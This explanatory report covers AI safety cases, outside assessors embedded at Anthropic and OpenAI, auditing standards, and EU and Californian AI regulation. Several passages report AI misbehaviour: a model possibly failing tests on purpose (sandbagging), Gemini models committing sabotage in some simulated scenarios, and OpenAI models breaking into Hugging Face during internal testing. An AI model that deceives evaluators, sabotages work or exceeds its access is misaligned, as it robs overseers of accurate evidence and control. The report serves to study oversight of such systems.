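To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if Gemini lacked an ability than if it had it. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the behaviour they measured, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked these abilities in real use.

One reason is that nine of the 11 awareness tests examine nearly the same thing, which is whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model with it. If a model failed nine independent tests, the odds that it lacked awareness would rise by a factor of:

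1.5^9 ≈ 38

If the nine tests were really one test repeated, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. The reviewers did not publish numbers like these because they thought any estimates would be too subjective.

They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The two on which Gemini matched people were weak evidence against the claim. The fifth also depended heavily on planning, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to stealth.

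DeepMind acknowledged the deeper problem of sandbagging, in which a model that understands it is being tested might fail on purpose. A failed test is therefore evidence of low awareness only if the model lacks the awareness to fake the result. There is no sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on purpose, and its muddled reasoning suggests it really lacked the ability to pass. But a model's written reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic found when it relied on what Claude wrote about its security tests.

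The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests could never be enough on their own, because safety-critical industries typically allow only around a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. This is a good reason to want other kinds of evidence, but the reviewers do not establish that one in a billion is the right standard for an AI model used inside a company.

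### Testing the product and assuring the organisation

In their third counter-case, the reviewers argued that test results cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without assurance about the organisation that builds and runs it. They described four gaps, any of which they thought could undermine confidence:

| Missing assurance | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Control of changes | The company tests one version and deploys another |
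| Integrity of the tests | A fault in the testing software makes a capable model look incapable |
| Governance | Managers under commercial pressure weaken the oversight that the case assumes |
| Culture and competence | Staff rely on a poorly chosen threshold and nobody challenges it |

DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on a preview version of Gemini labelled 03-25, but its conclusion covered versions up to 06-17. It assumed that abilities change roughly continuously from one version to the next. A single update can introduce a dangerous fault, as Waymo's did in August 2025, though the assumption may often hold and repeating every test for every version would be expensive.

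The safety case also had weaknesses of the kind in the last row. DeepMind said readers should take its human comparison figures "with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". A research team can reasonably publish such figures with a warning, but someone needs to improve them before a manager uses them to approve a deployment.

The reviewers support this counter-case mainly by citing practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, which does not prove that the same practice would make AI safer. A stronger argument comes from DeepMind's own assumption that it would oversee its models at least as closely as it oversees its employees. No test of a model can support this assumption, because it is about how the company behaves. DeepMind would need evidence such as how many of the model's code changes staff review, how long they spend on each, and how often they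 catch faults planted to test them.

### Which criticisms defeat the case

Some of the criticisms undermine the argument, while DeepMind could meet others by making a narrower claim:

| Criticism | Effect on the argument | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight has let severe harm happen | Defeats the premise that harm requires exceptional stealth | Evidence about the oversight of this model |
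| The model may have sandbagged | Would defeat the test evidence if true, but nobody has shown that it is | Tests designed to bring out hidden abilities |
| The tests overlap and cover one component | Weakens the evidence | More varied tests of the whole system |
| The main claim covers more than scheming | Narrows the claim | Reword it |
| Harm and setting are undefined | Makes the claim too vague to judge | Define both |
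| No clear conditions for expiry | Limits the case to versions like those tested | State what would trigger a new assessment |
| No assurance of the organisation | Defeats the case as the sole basis for deployment | Add evidence about process and governance |

The evidence still supports a weaker conclusion, that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as tested in spring 2025, was bad at most of these tasks and probably could not have carried out a long covert plan. The reviewers showed that DeepMind had not justified its much stronger claim, but they did not try to show that the model would cause severe harm.

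How much this matters depends on whether DeepMind used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it as research. DeepMind would need a complete list of hazards to decide whether to use a model throughout Google, but not to publish a research paper. The reviewers could not tell which purpose the case had, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

The public record does not settle whether the safety case was a formal condition of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched the model in late March without a key safety report, which critics said violated the company's public commitments. The safety case appeared in May, and Google's published description of the model cites it, but DeepMind may have had the argument or the results earlier. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe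 risks, described its thresholds for this kind of risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This suggests that the case was not a formal condition of release.

The reviewers' limited access also weakens some of their findings. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It may have lists of hazards, descriptions of its oversight or other documents that it did not publish. The reviewers can show that these were missing from the published case, but not that DeepMind never produced them. With closer contact, they could have asked for the missing material in the first few weeks and spent less time reconstructing it.

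### What DeepMind has changed

Google DeepMind has addressed some of these points, though possibly not because of the review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, ten days before the review, introduced a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches this level, DeepMind must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or putting it to high-risk use inside the company.

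The framework also requires a full assessment of a new version if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if DeepMind also believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This is closer to continuous assurance than a vague four-month period, but DeepMind itself judges whether the conditions are met.

DeepMind requires a safety case only for models that reach one of its higher, "critical" levels, and the level for stealth and awareness is not one of them. A future Gemini model could therefore cross the threshold that the 2025 case addressed without DeepMind having to write a new case on the subject.

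DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The 2025 case did not cover tendencies. The reviewers noted this at the start but did not pursue it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes simulated scenarios in which Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 per cent of the time. The rate rose to as much as 8 per cent when the automated auditor provoked them more strongly.

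Gemini sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and this usually made it behave more safely, so the measured rates of misbehaviour may be too low. They could also be too high, because the researchers were looking for sabotage and ordinary work may present fewer situations that encourage it. Low rates of misbehaviour also support safety in a different way from the original argument, which was meant to hold even if the model had bad aims.

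### Safety cases in current practice

DeepMind's case is more explicit than most. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 AI companies had published or announced frameworks for managing severe risks, and that several leading developers mentioned safety cases in theirs. But few companies were using safety cases, and experts disagreed about whether the method suits general-purpose AI. The update also cites research finding that even leading companies often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. The Nimrod's safety case had the same weakness in its claim about fuel leaks.

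Researchers' proposals have similar gaps. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025, most of them about AI. They found three common shortcomings:

- Authors did not specify what level of risk was acceptable.
- They did not consistently say how good the evidence had to be or how to trace it.
- At most 10 per cent of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

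The last figure describes published research and may not reflect what companies do in private.

Vague standards of acceptable risk can also let danger build up gradually. Suppose a company accepts each new version of a model if it causes at most 5 per cent more failures than the previous one. After ten versions, the failure rate could have risen by 63 per cent even though every version passed. Comparing each version with a fixed limit would prevent this.

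Customers who build on someone else's model face a further difficulty. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They reused DeepMind's safety case as one component of the company's own case, but withdrew its premise about oversight. They then had to consider what would happen if the company detected a problem too late. Switching off the agent, for example, would not remove its code from robots already in factories. The researchers point out that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for this purpose.

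Barrett and colleagues also worry that companies will use AI to write safety cases that seem coherent but that nobody there really understands. They propose that the person who approves a system should have to explain the case, use it to predict what the system will do, challenge it and revise it. Such a test could have exposed the officials and advisers who approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it properly. The researchers devised sample tests for the imaginary robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

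## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from published documents, so they could not tell what else the company had done. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside assessors into their offices and showing them internal records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reasons for placing outside assessors inside AI companies. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for a long time. Testing the model also reveals little about the controls around it. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

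Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing supports it, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Still, having an outside assessor present might not have been enough. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May and misjudged them, and an assessor could have done the same.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a broader version of this scrutiny in January. Their auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and would judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would cover four kinds of risk:

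- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data, or tampering with them
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

The auditors would examine the company's software, computing hardware and governance together, because a sound test of one part can give a false impression of the whole. DeepMind's safety case had this weakness because the company had mainly tested one of the system's 11 components. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

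The proposal has more than 40 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for companies that could gain business if audits became common.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

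| Level | What the audit provides | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Matches the best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
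| AAL-3 | An examination of the company's systems, processes and risks that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company divides computing power between projects.

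Suppose a company claims that its safety team approves every new model before anyone uses it internally. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the approval form for one model. At AAL-2, the auditor might check a full list of models against their approval dates and interview the people who signed the forms.

At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out the possibility that the company's list of models was false. The company could have run an unlisted model on computers the auditor never saw, and interviews would not expose this if everyone who knew lied. The auditor would therefore need trustworthy records of what all the company's computers had done. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research that would make the two highest levels possible.

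Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information, which could help competitors or criminals. They can show the most sensitive records only to certain auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or they can have an AI system summarise the records for the auditors. These summaries need their own checks, because an AI agent missed a set of relevant records when Anthropic searched for intrusions.

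### How long a conclusion lasts

An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically if an important assumption fails. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth periodically, because these usually change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as system settings.

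Suppose that on 2 March an auditor concludes that no employee acting alone can copy a company's most advanced model. The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|
| The system requires two people to approve every copy | Software reads the setting every hour |
| The company keeps the model in only two data centres | A review whenever the company adds a data centre |
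| Approvers refuse requests that lack a good reason | Interviews and a sample of past requests once a year |

In April the hourly check shows that an engineer has switched off the two-person rule to speed up an experiment. The auditor suspends the conclusion. The company restores the rule six hours later. The auditor then examines the four copies made in the meantime, finds nothing wrong and reinstates the conclusion.

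On 10 June the company starts running the model in a third data centre, which uses different software to control access. The conclusion expires that day, although nobody has stolen anything, and stays expired until the auditor examines the new site. A company with a yearly certificate could have kept displaying it for almost nine more months.

Conclusions with many assumptions could expire so often that everyone would ignore the expiries. If each assumption has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any week, independently of the others, a conclusion with three assumptions has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks. With ten assumptions, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. Auditors would therefore have to include only assumptions whose failure could change the conclusion.

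### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

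OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ in what each assessor examines and what it can publish:

| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from developing and using frontier models | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
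| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems in training, studied through the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only internally |

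Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding its better attempts with higher scores. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose its own priorities within the run it is examining. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo can include what employees say in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or check the records itself. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

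Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will have access for six weeks, starting in early December, to a handful of models and to selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves team members and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

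These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones in at least one respect. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. An assessor that can publish its conclusions and describe the redactions has more independence than one that needs approval for the whole text.

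The assessors' access still falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

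OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A narrow first trial is a reasonable way to find practical problems. But internal messages are the most likely place for an assessor to find doubts that never reached a formal report, like those of the testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off.

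### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its team began working inside the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, questioned staff and asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions in writing.

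METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its draft review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final review listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Anthropic's redactions were fairly small, and METR judged that they reasonably balanced secrecy and openness.

METR was more critical the next year. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because new abilities could arrive before the company has prepared safeguards for them. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

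### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Between August and October, METR investigated the same question with much more access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result. AP (2026) reported the finding the same day.

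According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

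| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the score had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025, a rate 1.9 times as high would be 19 points a year. The figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the true earlier rate had been 13.6 points a year, a rate of 19 would be only 1.4 times as high. Anthropic's models might also be less closely tuned to these tests than other companies' models.

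METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the upper end. There is therefore fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI alone has doubled its pace.

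Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to its competitors. But the redactions went much further than those in 2025. Readers can check the 2025 review against most of Anthropic's original argument, but for the 2026 assessment they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, so METR's independence matters more.

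### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the unredacted one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unredacted version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. It considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

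METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

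An outcome audit could not have found this problem, because nobody had been harmed. Readers of the public report could not have found it either, because they saw only the less informative wording. This is one of the clearest examples so far of a finding that required inside access. It shows that METR could correct a company's account of its risks, but it does not yet show that the correction reduced those risks.

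### Internal audit

Outside assessors see part of a company for a limited time, while an internal audit department can examine the company all year. Internal auditors are employees, but they do not build or run the systems they examine. They usually report to the board of directors so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings. They can also follow up on small problems and read internal messages without negotiating for access.

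The weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays their salaries and can ignore them. BP's own auditors reported that its Texas City refinery was in poor condition, but BP kept cutting the refinery's budget. Internal auditors need both accurate findings and the standing that US bank regulators require for effective challenge.

Internal and outside audits can support each other. Suppose internal auditors report in March that an AI company has no record of who approved two of its last ten models, and managers promise to fix this by June. An outside assessor who arrives in September can read the report, check the approvals since June and tell the public whether the managers kept their promise.

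AI companies already have some elements of this arrangement. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote its own review of the 2025 sabotage report, and METR read an unredacted draft. At OpenAI, Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee, bypassing the managers who control both.

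### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, voluntarily committing, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

OpenAI presents its four assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

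If he is right, a company can keep its pledge under the Accord by giving assessors narrow access that it controls. The Accord may make outside scrutiny more common, but readers will need to check each assessor's terms to judge how useful that scrutiny is.

### Who pays the assessors

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. If an auditor earns $3 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the work for another four years, a harsh report that loses the contract would cost it $12 million. A related problem arose in New York, where some employers paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to publish them.

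According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce and its staff also take no payment for the OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

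Unpaid assessors can still have ties to AI companies. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally count close personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

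He wrote this in September. METR's criticism of the August report is evidence that it is willing to criticise despite its ties, but one critical finding does not show that it would be equally frank about everything. Stricter rules can be justified without proof that anyone has been biased, and Brundage and colleagues propose several. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

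Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, since OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. The work may well make training safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as a check on OpenAI.

### Missing standards and scarce experts

An audit needs criteria, and there are few agreed criteria for frontier AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR could judge that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration without an industry standard, because it compared the report with the company's private evidence, but judging Anthropic's safeguards adequate would require such a standard.

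OpenAI has proposed its own criteria for outside assessment, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* as four areas and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay can prevent criminals from exploiting a flaw, but a company should not be the main author of the rules for judging it. Brundage and colleagues would have a nonprofit body set the standards under government approval and give it the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

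A smaller step is to standardise how assessors describe their working conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to record the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. This would help readers compare its report with others, for example on whether the assessor could interview anyone or only people on an approved list.

Expert staff may be harder to secure than funding or rules. METR's assessment of acceleration took about 28 weeks of one person's work. If six AI companies each needed five assessments of that size twice a year, the work would occupy about 32 people full-time. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but few people have the skills, and AI companies want to hire many of them. Rules that make auditors wait before joining an AI company would protect their independence but might make auditing less attractive.

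Commercial firms could provide more staff. Accenture already works with Anthropic, and large consultancies know how to examine governance and security. Because they sell these services, their support for mandatory audits would deserve the same caution as an AI company's claim that audits are unnecessary. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator at Anthropic, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

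### Who decides what assessors see

An honest assessor can reach a wrong conclusion if the company chooses the evidence. Suppose OpenAI had 20 internal tests and four of them were badly flawed. An assessor who picked five at random would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one flawed test. If OpenAI picked the five, it could leave out all four flawed ones. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but Transluce's terms limit its assessment to selected tests.

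Publishing refused requests is a partial remedy. If Transluce asks for all 20 tests and reports that it received five, readers can judge how far to trust its conclusion. But this works only for evidence the assessor knows to ask for. Von Arx's complaint about interviews is therefore important, since employees can tell an assessor about records that are not on any list.

Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and the bank cannot send them away. Unless a law or contract prevents it, an AI company can end an assessor's access after a critical report. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which gives METR some protection while the public is paying attention.

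A contract could better protect the assessor by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the company end it early only for a stated reason, such as a leak of confidential information. It could also give the assessor the right to publish that reason. These terms would make it harder for a company to remove METR just before METR reported a dangerous training run, though they would not let METR stop the run.

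## Laws that require checks before and after release

Unlike METR at Anthropic, officials who enforce a law have legal powers to investigate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office enter the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, copy their records and question their staff. But companies themselves carry out most of the checks the Act requires, and US state laws on frontier AI have so far relied mainly on developers' disclosures.

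### Software that ranks job applicants

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit decisions. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to sue, which is one of the conditions under which Steven Shavell's analysis favours regulation.

Suppose a company in Dublin sells software that ranks job applicants, and a Spanish supermarket chain uses it. The Act calls the seller the provider and the supermarket the deployer. The provider has most of the duties:

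| Duty | Who carries it out | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Finding and reducing foreseeable risks, such as unfair rejection of disabled applicants, throughout the software's life |
| Quality management | Provider | Written procedures for design, data, testing and changes |
| Conformity assessment | Provider, with no outside assessor | Checking before sale that the software meets the Act's requirements |
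| Post-market monitoring | Provider, partly with employers' data | Tracking how the software performs in use |
| Serious-incident reporting | Provider | Telling the authorities about serious harm and investigating it |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documents to judge whether the software also meets them. It also checks that the software's design process and monitoring plan match those documents.

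A company that sells facial recognition software may need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, to assess its product. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the rule, the company can assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised technical standards. A notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documents, and continues to monitor the company afterwards.

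Michael Brooks objected that safety cases for driverless cars would let companies grade their own work, and the same objection can be made against self-assessment for hiring software. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring systems without a new act of the European Parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the Dublin company adds a feature that scores video interviews, it will probably need a new assessment. But if the company stated in its original documents that the software would adjust its rankings every month in response to recruiters' choices, within stated limits, those adjustments do not count as substantial modifications. This rule is closer to continuous assurance than New York City's yearly bias audit is. The planned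 adjustments could still introduce faults, which the company depends on monitoring to find.

### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU delayed the requirements because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

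The article on incident reporting applies only to high-risk systems. The amendments don't postpone that article directly, but they do postpone the rules that define those systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the start of reporting for systems like hiring software.

Older software may be exempt for much longer. If the Dublin company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

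The exemption spares companies from reassessing products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Suppose the company finds in 2029 that its software undervalues applicants who have taken career breaks, and that fixing this would require a redesign. The redesign would bring the whole system under the Act, so the company might choose a smaller, less effective change.

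### When the reporting deadline starts

The provider's technical documents must include a plan for monitoring the software after release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made a template binding, but the template will now be voluntary so that companies can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

A good plan could find some faults much sooner than a yearly audit. Suppose the software assesses 1,000 women a week and shortlists 20 per cent of them, and then an update cuts the share to 16 per cent. The weekly figure typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, so a four-point fall would stand out after one week.

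Comparing applicants by ethnic origin or disability is harder, because European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The amendments let providers and employers use this data for high-risk systems when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not work. That could reduce the missing data that weakened many of New York's audits, if applicants are willing to give the information.

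The provider must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For hiring software, the most likely incident is unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days for a death
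- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider must then investigate and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider would send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

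All three deadlines run from the day the provider or the employer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an update on 1 March 2028 causes the software to discriminate against older applicants, and nobody notices until 1 December. The provider has until 16 December to report it, 290 days after the update. The Act limits only the last 15 of those days. The time taken to notice the problem, here 275 days, depends on the quality of the provider's monitoring, for which the Act sets no comparable deadline.

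### The most capable general-purpose models

The Dublin company may have built its software on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The Act's separate duties for those developers began to apply in August 2025. They are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) lists the main duties for developers of these models, who must evaluate them, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission.

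A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its chapter on safety and security turns the general duties into a sequence of steps:

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will manage severe risks, and gives it to the AI Office.
2. For each model, it identifies possible risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
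3. It tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it has set in advance.
4. It adds safeguards if they are needed, and gives the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model.
5. It monitors the model after release and updates the report if new evidence undermines the justification.

The report resembles a safety case, and the last step is a form of continuous assurance. Under the Code, independent evaluators should also generally examine the model, with exceptions such as when it is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe.

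The Dublin company's software and the model inside it therefore go through different checks. The model's developer looks for catastrophic risks, while the software company looks for unfair rankings. Neither check replaces the other, since a model that would not help terrorists can still rank job applicants unfairly. If one company makes both the model and the hiring software, the AI Office supervises the software as well. Otherwise, national authorities supervise the software.

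### California's reliance on disclosure

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to report certain incidents to the state.

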